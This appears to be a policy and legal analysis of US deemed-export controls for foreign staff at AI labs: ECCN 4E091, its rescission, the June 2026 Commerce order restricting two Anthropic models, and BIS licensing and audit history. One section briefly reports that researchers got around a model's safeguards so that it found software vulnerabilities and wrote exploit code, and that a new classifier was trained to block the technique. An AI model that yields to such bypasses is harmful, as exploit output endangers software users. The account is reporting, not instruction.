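The table assumes that none of these people has a green card and that all of them receive the weights. License Exception AIA would probably not have helped those who needed a license. BIS wrote it for entities that store weights in a secure facility, so it fits poorly when an individual receives a copy at someone else's lab.

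BIS did not explain the exclusion in its introduction to the rule. One likely reason is that it wanted American companies, which employ many foreign researchers, to keep their lead in AI. If a lab had needed a license before a new foreign employee could handle its best model, it might have lost months of that person's work or hired someone else.

The exclusion still fits poorly with BIS's warning about a single leak, since employees often have the most direct access to weights. A permanent employee could have copied the weights and sent them abroad. That would have been an export without the required license, and a crime if done willfully, but BIS would have had no license file showing that the employee had ever received them.

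### Iranian, Syrian and North Korean employees

The exclusion may not have covered employees from three countries. BIS controlled 4E091 separately for regional stability and anti-terrorism. The worldwide license requirement implemented the regional stability control, and the exclusion applied only to the requirements "in this paragraph (a)(13)".

The anti-terrorism control also covered the whole entry. In the rule's introduction, BIS said this control required a license for Iran, Syria and North Korea, and noted further restrictions elsewhere in the EAR. The January rule contained no employee exclusion from this control. An American lab that released 4E091 weights to an Iranian citizen on a work visa would have made a deemed export to Iran and, on the wording of the rule, would probably have needed a license.

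This is the better reading of the rule, but it is not settled. The EAR have separate provisions for each of the three countries, and those would have determined exactly how the control applied to people inside the United States. BIS never published a decision on the question, and had little reason to after it stopped enforcing the rule.

If this reading is correct, BIS could have held files on a lab's Iranian employees and none on their Chinese colleagues who worked with the same weights. The difference would have arisen because BIS attached two controls to one entry and wrote an exclusion for only one of them. It would not have reflected which employees BIS considered more dangerous, since much of BIS's reasoning in the rule concerned China, and BIS regularly applied a presumption of denial to exports of advanced chips there.

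The control would have affected few employees because it did not apply to people who had later become citizens of another country or received a green card or asylum in the United States.

### Withdrawal and removal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, because BIS wanted to give them time to study the rule and comment on it. BIS expected the whole rule, including the much larger part on chips, to result in about 800 additional submissions from companies.

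On May 13, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Companies therefore never had to comply with 4E091 while BIS intended to punish violations.

The announcement did not remove 4E091 from the regulations. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), another law firm's alert, stated that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission. BIS had to publish a new rule to complete the rescission, which it did 18 months later. Until then, a company that looked up 4E091 would still have found a worldwide license requirement. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during this period which parts of the rule remained valid, particularly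 those that repeated BIS's earlier guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed the rescission in its rule on remote access to chips, published in the Federal Register on November 19, 2026 (91 FR 74970). It kept a few parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing. But it removed 4E091, and in its summary of the November rule it mentions no replacement control on weights.

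The two administrations disagreed mainly about the rule's drawbacks. The Biden administration thought the rule was narrow enough to leave most AI trade unaffected. It hoped that slowing the spread of the most advanced weights would give researchers time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before copies reached other countries. Foreign companies could still use the models through their developers' servers, and some could qualify to receive the weights.

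The Trump administration replied that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and that it damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and American allies had also protested the rule.

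These objections apply more strongly to the rules on chips than to 4E091. Many companies and countries buy advanced chips, and the rule limited how many most countries could receive. Very few developers had models above the threshold, and they already guarded the weights closely. The diplomatic complaint has some merit for weights, because a company from Poland or Switzerland faced a presumption of denial that one from Belgium did not. But the May 2025 announcement does not mention model weights. BIS withdrew the control without arguing that foreign access to weights was safe, or that 4E091 would have failed to protect them.

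Labs therefore had little reason to apply for 4E091 licenses during those 22 months. Before May 2025 they did not have to comply, and afterwards BIS had promised not to enforce the requirement. A lab's lack of a 4E091 license from this period is not evidence that it kept foreign nationals away from its weights, or that it broke a rule by sharing them.

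## The June 2026 license order for two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of its AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations at the time, but BIS was not enforcing it. For the next 18 days, Anthropic needed a license to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

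### Is-informed letters

An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS telling a named company that it needs a license for specified exports. BIS can send one about any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology that the company could otherwise share with most foreign nationals.

An is-informed letter applies to one company, and BIS sends it privately. Entry 4E091, a published classification, applied to every developer whose model exceeded its threshold, and anyone could read it in the Federal Register. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that is-informed letters take effect at once, so BIS can avoid the delay of public comment, and that BIS has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

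The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that they do not have to approve is-informed letters. He said the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. More departments could therefore have reviewed an application to release Fable 5 to a single engineer than reviewed the letter that made the application necessary.

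### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this on June 11. The next day, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. A letter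 from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, before that Friday, the government had never indicated that it saw the export of Fable 5 as a national security threat.

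They also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order, and Jassy's call may have prompted a decision that some officials already wanted. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had extended access to an earlier version of Mythos to about 50 organizations beyond the 111 the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Kessler later denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it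 came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Bloomberg obtained the letter and quoted its central sentence in an article that the Nigerian outlet News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models, including any deemed export, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

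The June order restricted people who worked at American labs much more than the 2025 rule on 4E091, which exempted permanent staff from its worldwide license requirement. The order had no such exemption and applied regardless of a foreign employee's country, so Anthropic needed a license for a British engineer as much as for a Chinese one.

The order did not cover green-card holders because they are not foreign persons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported in its headline that a well-known researcher had lost access because he was not American, but explained in the article that his green card exempted him.

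The order could have produced an unusually full set of license files. BIS normally accepts only one foreign person per deemed-export application, so unless Lutnick's letter set different procedures, Anthropic would have had to apply separately for each foreign employee who needed the models. But Commerce withdrew the license requirement, first for some people and then for everyone.

### Why Anthropic cut off all its customers

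The order did not apply to American customers, but Anthropic cut them off too. The company explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and that the order took effect immediately.

The order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, so Anthropic could not have identified everyone it covered from internet addresses, which may show roughly where a user is. A passport would not always have been enough either. Anthropic could serve a customer in Seattle with a Canadian passport if she had a green card, but not if she had a work visa. To sort its users correctly, it would have needed proof of citizenship, permanent residency or protected status from each of them. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

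Checks on account holders would have missed some users, because many people use a model through their employer's software. A company's coding tool might send requests to Fable 5 for hundreds of employees, and Anthropic would not necessarily know who had typed each one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, including through internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic would have had to rely on its business customers to do this properly.

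Anthropic could check its own staff more easily than its customers. American employers have to verify that each new employee may work in the country, so the company should have been able to work out fairly quickly which employees were foreign persons. The difficulty of checking customers therefore explains the public shutdown, but not what happened inside the company.

### The partner release and the withdrawal

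On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, this time to its chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the letter. Lutnick had decided that there were enough safeguards to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide it to the organizations listed in an annex to the letter. Semafor reported that these were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

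The letter also removed the license requirement for those organizations' foreign employees and for Anthropic's own. By approving whole organizations, Commerce avoided having to check each user's nationality. If a bank was on the list, its Indian and French employees could use Mythos 5 on the same terms as their American colleagues. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

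The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. From June 26, Anthropic could give its foreign employees Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a license to give them Fable 5, the safer public version. If the order covered weights, this distinction made little sense, since the two versions had the same underlying model. Commerce may have put off its decision on Fable 5 because Anthropic wanted to return that version to the public.

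A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the whole requirement. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes Lutnick's statement that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export either model, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to the Reuters report *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* on techpartner.news. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the technique Amazon had discovered more than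 99 percent of the time.

In these accounts, Anthropic made no commitments about its foreign employees, such as screening them or limiting which of them could handle the models. This suggests that Commerce was mainly worried about customers, and that the order covered staff because its wording covered every foreign person.

### The powers Commerce cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, Commerce can set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under 15 CFR 744.22(b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports because the items pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

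Lutnick also cited this risk in the letter. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, in an article the Miami Herald carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

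The order also went well beyond the stated risk. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Commerce cited a rule about a defined set of countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds was unprecedented.

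Commerce could answer that intelligence services can hide behind customers in friendly countries, so a restriction on Chinese and Russian users alone would be easy to evade. The suspicions about the South Korean company fit this argument. The argument is much weaker for a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office, since Anthropic knows who she is and can monitor what she does.

On June 18, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before it treated the models as an emerging technology. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what evidence Commerce had and who had assessed it. Kessler answered in July that is-informed letters need no interagency review. That may be enough for section 744.22(b), but it does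 not explain why Commerce could skip the process in section 4817 if it also relied on that statute.

### Is hosted access an export?

The central sentence of the June 12 letter required a license to export or release the models, and did not mention using them on Anthropic's servers. Under a narrow reading, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers, because the weights never left those servers, but neither side read the letter that way. Anthropic described it as an order to suspend "all access" by foreign nationals, and when Lutnick loosened it two weeks later, he wrote of letting partners "access" Mythos 5.

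Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about its legal authority, and Anthropic did not argue the legal question in its public statements. Anthropic objected that the evidence was thin and the process unfair, and said it supported a power to block unsafe models under a clear statute. Most of the public argument about hosted access therefore came from lawyers and academics.

The Harvard Law Review essay makes the fullest case that hosted access is not an export. It argues that a reply from Fable 5 reveals none of the model's weights, architecture or code, so it is not a release. It also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, and BIS's older position on cloud computing.

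In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence for this, but not proof, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt that an agency already has it.

One argument for Commerce relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese labs do this. If a foreign user can extract much of a model's ability through its answers, Commerce could argue that access amounts to a release. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports.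 The possibility of laborious extraction therefore does not seem to be enough to make access a release.

Rozenshtein also suggests an argument based on the model's answers. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that explanation might count as technology, and the user would have received it. This is the better argument, because it does not depend on treating use of the model as possession of it. But it would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign users, most of whom would never ask for such instructions. Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than any type of output.

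Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export law deals with the transfer of things, while the model stays in the United States and people abroad use its capabilities. A foreign intelligence service that wants to find software vulnerabilities may care little whether it has the weights or just an account. That is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but the current wording of the EAR better supports the view that hosted access is not an export.

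The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the EAR's exclusion for published software might cover the models because so many people could use them. This seems doubtful, since Anthropic published neither the weights nor the code. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Herrera and Nolan also note that the order might raise First Amendment problems, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

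On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

The order's legal basis was strongest for a much smaller group, the Anthropic employees who handled the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay distinguishes employees who use them directly from people who only send prompts. Commerce would not have needed a new theory of hosted access to cover a foreign engineer who received a copy of the weights in San Francisco, but it would still have had to justify the license requirement itself. Rozenshtein also warns that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

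### Anthropic's foreign employees

Anthropic confirmed in its June 12 statement that the order covered its foreign employees. The company also said there that it was disabling the models for "all our customers" and, later, for "all users". It did not say whether employees counted as users, or whether its American staff could keep working with the models internally.

Anthropic may have cut off access to the models for its whole staff or only for its foreign employees. Or it may have stopped foreign employees from handling the weights but let them send prompts, if its lawyers thought that hosted access was not an export. Letting them send prompts would have been risky, given the penalties in the letter and the company's description of the order.

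Before Commerce lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report, trained the new classifier and measured how well it blocked the bypass. People at the company must have been able to run the model for at least some of this work. They may all have been US citizens or green-card holders, but Anthropic did not say who did the work.

Press reports about the staff mostly cover what managers told them. NDTV, retelling a New York Times article, reports that the explanations changed. Some employees heard at first that foreign companies might gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security vulnerability. One employee asked colleagues what they were telling clients. NDTV does not report which employees lost access to the models.

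It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever applied for a license. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply, but the company's account of the 18 days mentions only talks with the government, technical reviews and new safeguards. The June 26 letter ended the requirement for Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic could have applied for a Fable 5 license at any time before June 30 without either the company or the government disclosing it.

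The June 26 letter shows that Commerce still regarded Anthropic's foreign employees as covered up to that date, since it would otherwise have had no reason to release them, but it doesn't establish that they had actually been without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

### How the facts became public

The public learned about the order almost entirely from Anthropic and from journalists who had seen the letters or spoken to officials. Even the four House members wrote that their understanding came from public accounts and conversations with experts.

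| What the public learned | Date in 2026 | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic needed a license for foreign persons, including those in the United States | June 12 | Axios, from the letter and an official |
| The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees | June 12 | Anthropic's statement |
| The stated risk was use by foreign military intelligence | June 15 | Reuters, from a copy of the letter |
| The wording of the order | June 16 | Bloomberg, from a copy of the letter |
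| Partners and Anthropic's foreign employees could receive Mythos 5 | June 26 | Semafor, from the second letter |
| Commerce had withdrawn the requirement for both models | June 30 | Anthropic's announcement, and Reuters from the third letter |
| The order had no interagency review | July | Kessler's testimony to Congress |

Anthropic had little choice about making some of this public, because it had to explain to its customers why two models had disappeared. An order covering only the weights would have affected some employees but no customers, so Anthropic could have complied without visibly changing its products, and outsiders might never have heard of the order.

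### Other developers

The four House members asked whether Commerce had sent or intended to send similar letters to other AI developers. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to apply such controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities.

OpenAI faced a less formal restriction. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and called the limit a short-term step. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary process in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose early users.

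Developers have reason to take such requests seriously after what happened to Anthropic. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab cooperate with a voluntary process. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Mayer Brown warned that other labs might need licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain their AI systems if the June order is read broadly. The firm suggested that, instead of sending more letters, BIS publish technical criteria in a temporary category of the Commerce Control List so that every developer would know which models worried the government.

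BIS could send another lab an is-informed letter without announcing it. A letter that stopped a popular product would probably become public within hours, as Anthropic's did, but one about a few foreign engineers' access to unreleased weights might not. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that no other lab has received such a letter.

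## What a license file records and what it misses

Most of what an AI lab shows its foreign employees needs no license. The most likely exception in the earlier examples was a Chinese engineer working on a new chip. If the chip uses gate-all-around transistors and the lab hired him in 2025, too late for BIS's general order to cover him, the lab would have to apply to BIS for a license before showing him how to develop or produce such chips, and BIS would then have a file on him.

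### The application

The lab applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, using the same form as exporters of goods. It enters the engineer as the "ultimate consignee", normally the party that receives a shipment, and gives his American address with China as the country. The form requires a dollar value, but BIS accepts a nominal $1. The lab must identify the technology by its ECCN, in this case 3E905, not by a trade name.

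The lab sends the form with a letter of explanation, a résumé, a technology control plan, and copies of the engineer's passport, visa and work authorization.

The letter is mostly about the job. The lab gives the exact address where it will release the technology and any other place the engineer is likely to work while the license lasts. It describes the technology, what he will do with it, and whether he will receive it by reading, inspecting equipment or talking to colleagues. BIS also asks what the lab expects to gain from his work, whom he will work with, and whether comparable technology is available abroad. It does not accept "for research purposes" as a description of the end use. The letter must also limit the release. For example, the lab might ask to show him the technology for one chip's layout but not for the manufacturer's whole production process.

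The résumé is more detailed than one for a job application. It lists the engineer's schools, employers and publications, and the lab must explain any gaps. It also gives his branch, rank and duties in any military service, even if compulsory. BIS requires his place of birth and any other citizenships or permanent residencies he holds, and asks about family or property in the United States.

BIS decided in 2006 not to base the license requirement on country of birth, but it considers country of birth when judging the risk that someone will divert the technology. If a Canadian citizen born in China needed a license, his file would therefore show his ties to China. But many releases to Canadians need no license, so BIS has no file that would record such ties.

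In the technology control plan, the lab explains how it will keep the technology from other foreign employees not authorized to receive it. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The lab does the personnel screening itself, and BIS's list does not specify what the screening must involve.

### The review

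The employer supplies nearly everything in the file so far, and a BIS licensing officer has to check it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) lists the steps for reviewing applications to export to China. The officer confirms that the form is complete, the names and addresses are valid, and the ECCN fits the technology. The officer also checks that the stated use is plausible and that the recipient is allowed to receive the item. BIS's enforcement staff can recommend for or against approval, and a senior licensing officer reviews the decision.

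The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application. *Export Controls* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes their roles in deemed-export cases. State considered whether the technology might contribute to weapons proliferation. Energy mainly handled nuclear uses and drew on its national laboratories. Defense examined technical, policy and intelligence concerns, and asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about foreign nationals from certain countries. The FBI checked its records when Commerce asked.

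Under the EAR, each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial after BIS refers an application to it. If a department does not answer in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. When departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, this committee reviewed 614 cases that year, out of about 38,000 applications of all kinds, and 45 of those cases went on to more senior officials.

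The statutory benchmark for the whole process is 90 days. BIS took an average of 62 days in calendar year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, compared with 38 days in fiscal year 2023. BIS attributes some of the 2025 delay to a 43-day government shutdown.

These averages cover all licenses, most of them for goods, and some applications take much longer. The US-China Business Council (2026), an industry group, surveyed companies about applications that had been pending for one to two years. Fifty-six percent of the companies said that comparable licenses used to take one to three months. A delay of one to two years could mean that the chip engineer never works on the project the lab hired him for.

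### The license and its conditions

BIS's policy is to approve a deemed-export application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions. The standard conditions include three duties:

- The employer reports to BIS once a year on whether the person's immigration or employment status has changed. If the person has left, it gives the reason and any new employer, if it knows them.
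- The foreign employee certifies in writing that he understands the license and will not pass the technology on without any authorization that the EAR require.
- The employer sets up procedures to make sure that everyone keeps to the conditions, and gives BIS a copy if asked.

BIS can add conditions to individual licenses, and GAO reported in 2011 that almost all deemed-export licenses had security conditions. Some barred the foreign national from using high-performance computers without monitoring, or from helping to design computers above a certain performance limit. Others barred access to technical data on advanced microprocessors or on certain lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips. Defense officials told GAO that they would not have recommended approving many applications without such conditions.

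Licenses under the EAR generally last four years. After that, the lab needs an extension or a new license to keep releasing the technology. A deemed-export license can also end early, because it is valid only while the engineer has a valid visa and work authorization. If he receives a green card, he no longer needs the license, and BIS stops asking for yearly reports.

The yearly reports are not always accurate. BIS warns employers that applicants "often indicate 'no change'" when a visa or work permit has expired. An employer could make this mistake unintentionally, but until BIS noticed, the file would show a lapsed license as valid.

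The EAR also require the employer to keep its own records of the release for five years. These may be more informative than BIS's file, which lists only what the employer had permission to show the engineer. A lab that logs who opens its chip designs can tell which documents he read and when, but the standard conditions do not require it to send BIS those logs.

### What approval means

A deemed-export license permits one employer to release specified technology to one person under certain conditions. As with a security clearance, officials look into the person's background first. But a clearance rests on an investigation of the person and is a judgment that the government can trust them with classified information up to a certain level, while a deemed-export license covers only the technology and the job in the application. If the chip engineer moves to another lab, his new employer must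 apply for its own license, even if he will do the same work.

BIS considers both the person's character and the licensing policy for the technology, which may be stricter for some countries than for others. It could therefore deny an application to show one technology to an engineer with a clean record, and approve another to show the same engineer a less sensitive technology.

Licensing officers check whether the foreign employee is allowed to receive the technology, and the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency may search their records. The employee has usually also been through the State Department's visa process. But the depth of the review varies. A BIS unit gathers information from intelligence and other sources on the foreign parties in license applications. BIS reported that the unit provided information on 629 applications in fiscal year 2023, which is fewer than 2 percent of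 the total. Other agencies may have looked into more of them. BIS's guidelines for deemed exports don't mention interviewing the foreign employee or anyone who knows him.

Approval also does not show that the person received the technology. The lab might cancel the chip project, or the engineer might move to a different team. The yearly report would not necessarily reveal this, because BIS asks about his visa and whether he still works there, not what he has seen. A colleague who works with the designs every day, meanwhile, may not need a license at all.

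An employer can hold licenses it does not need. In 2007, a Commerce presentation led officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to worry that they might need deemed-export licenses for the agency's foreign scientists. According to GAO, Commerce told NIH to apply. NIH submitted 37 applications from August 2008 to December 2009. Commerce approved 28 and returned 9 without a decision. Commerce then told NIH that the agency's work counted as fundamental research and that it could stop applying, although the regulation had not changed. Someone counting NIH's licenses would have wrongly concluded that 28 of its scientists worked with technology that required a license.

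For years, Commerce had little means of checking whether employers kept to the license conditions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the first of several federal audits to deal with the problem, found that Commerce had no program to monitor compliance with the security conditions. It recommended that Commerce create one with Defense, State and Energy, concentrating on the highest risks. Commerce replied that its monitoring was already effective, but that it would explore whether the idea was practical.

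In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general reached the same conclusion as GAO. Commerce was not inspecting the sites where employers released the technology, and said it lacked the resources to do so. As a result, the same companies kept receiving new licenses whether or not they had complied with the old ones. Commerce started a monitoring program in fiscal year 2006 but, according to GAO, ended it after fiscal year 2007 because of budget constraints and competing priorities. During this time, many licenses still stated that Commerce would monitor the conditions.

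GAO later noted that Commerce had taken action to set up a monitoring program again. That makes it more likely that someone has checked compliance with the conditions of a recent license. But a file that records no violations is still weak evidence of compliance unless it also shows that someone looked for them.

### How many people have licenses

BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, but the main text of its annual report does not say how many were for deemed exports. BIS has published separate statistics on deemed exports in its *Deemed Export Licensing Archive*, which goes back to 2014. The latest edition listed alongside BIS's other licensing analyses covers 2018 to 2022. BIS created ECCN 4E091 and restricted Anthropic's models after that period, so the statistics cannot show how either measure affected licensing.

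Older figures suggest that deemed exports are a small part of BIS's work. BIS's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* gives 1,016 deemed-export cases for that year and 1,026 for the year before. In 2001 Commerce approved 822 requests and rejected three. BIS probably returned most of the rest without a decision, as it does when an application is incomplete or unnecessary. The low rejection rate does not necessarily mean that the review was lax, because employers may not apply when they expect a refusal, and BIS can address its doubts by adding conditions.

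The 2011 audit has the most detailed breakdown of who received licenses. GAO examined Commerce's licensing data for fiscal years 2004 to 2009, when licenses covered 3,985 foreign nationals, or about 660 a year. Of these, 55 percent came from one country and 11 percent from another, but GAO did not name the countries in the public version. The technologies were mainly computers (32 percent), telecommunications and information security (26 percent) and electronics (25 percent). These categories are too broad to show how many licenses, if any, concerned AI.

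GAO then compared the licenses with H-1B visas, the main visas for skilled workers. It chose 13 "countries of concern" and counted how many of their citizens the government had approved for these visas in engineering, computers, and the physical and life sciences.

| Fiscal years 2004 to 2009 | H-1B approvals in these fields | People with deemed-export licenses | Approvals for each license holder |
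|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 countries | About 1.05 million | 3,178 | About 330 |
| Country with the most visas | About 818,000 | 444 | About 1,840 |
| Country with the most licenses | About 149,000 | 2,184 | About 68 |

India very probably accounts for the most visas and China for the most licenses. China's much higher licensing rate fits the rules, since many technologies need a license for China but not for India. The type of work people from each country did may also have mattered.

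Commerce objected that the numbers were about as expected. Roughly 0.3 percent of ordinary export transactions needed a Commerce license, and 3,200 license holders were also about 0.3 percent of 1.05 million visas. GAO answered that Commerce had given no reason why the two percentages should be comparable. GAO was right, because the share of shipments that need a license does not indicate how many engineers need one.

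Commerce also had better arguments. It pointed out that a license exception let companies release some technology to citizens of three of the 13 countries, and that these releases do not appear in the licensing data. It also argued that companies had moved research abroad and that employers have their own reasons to protect valuable technology. But Commerce's enforcement officials told GAO that many small and medium-sized employers had no mechanisms for protecting sensitive technology.

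GAO's comparison cannot show how many employers broke the rules. GAO acknowledged that not every H-1B holder needs a deemed-export license. Someone who writes ordinary business software, for example, does not need one. Students and visitors on other visas can also need licenses. Measuring compliance would require knowing how many foreign nationals received technology that required a license and how many of them had one.

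GAO recommended that Commerce take a sample of H-1B holders in fields such as computers, electronics and biotechnology, look at their jobs and determine whether their employers should have applied for licenses. Commerce agreed, but GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented because Commerce had neither carried out the assessment nor tried to identify weaknesses in the system. The share of required licenses that employers obtain therefore remains unknown.

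### Employers who never apply

An employer that does not know about the deemed-export rule will not apply for a license. In 2004 the inspector general found that Commerce's outreach on the rule reached mainly companies that were already applying. Commerce later planned to contact about 300 companies and universities, but reached only about 11 percent of them after a budget cut and the departure of three staff members.

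For the 2011 audit, GAO met with 33 companies, universities and other organizations in Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Most of their representatives thought that many small and medium-sized companies had not heard of the deemed-export licensing requirement, especially in fast-growing fields such as biotechnology. GAO did not choose these organizations at random, so their views may not be typical, but Commerce, FBI and immigration enforcement officials agreed with them. A new AI company might also be unaware of the requirement if it grew quickly and had never exported goods.

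Commerce could also have used visa records to look for missing licenses. In fiscal year 2001 it screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad and referred about 160 possible cases to its field offices. By fiscal year 2009 it screened only 150 applications and referred one. Commerce explained that it now followed leads and intelligence, and that reviewing every application would overwhelm its staff with data. It told GAO that the change had led to better investigations, but provided no evidence.

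The auditors' main recommendations, and what Commerce did about them, were as follows.

| Recommendation | Who made it | Commerce's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor compliance with license conditions | GAO in 2002, inspector general in 2004 | Defended its monitoring, then promised a pilot program | Ran a program in fiscal years 2006 and 2007, and took new action after 2011 |
| Use all immigration data to find unlicensed releases | GAO in 2002 | Agreed | Had not done so by 2011, but later set up procedures |
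| Reach employers that have never applied | Inspector general in 2004, GAO in 2006 | Prepared outreach plans | Did not carry out all of them, but took further action after 2011 |
| Change the definition of "use" technology | Inspector general in 2004 | Sought comments and clarified the definition in 2006 | Kept the wording, and some confusion remained |
| Check a sample of visa holders for missing licenses | GAO in 2011 | Agreed | Did not do it |
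| Report to Congress on the earlier recommendations | GAO in 2011 | Did not comment | Did not do it |

Commerce became more active with employers that had no licenses. In 2020 BIS made more than 658 enforcement visits to companies that had never applied for a deemed-export license, and opened 77 cases about possible violations, according to Export Compliance Daily (2021), a trade publication. GAO's criticism still applies to this work because, without an assessment of where the risks were, Commerce could not be sure it was contacting the right companies.

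### Releases that leave no file

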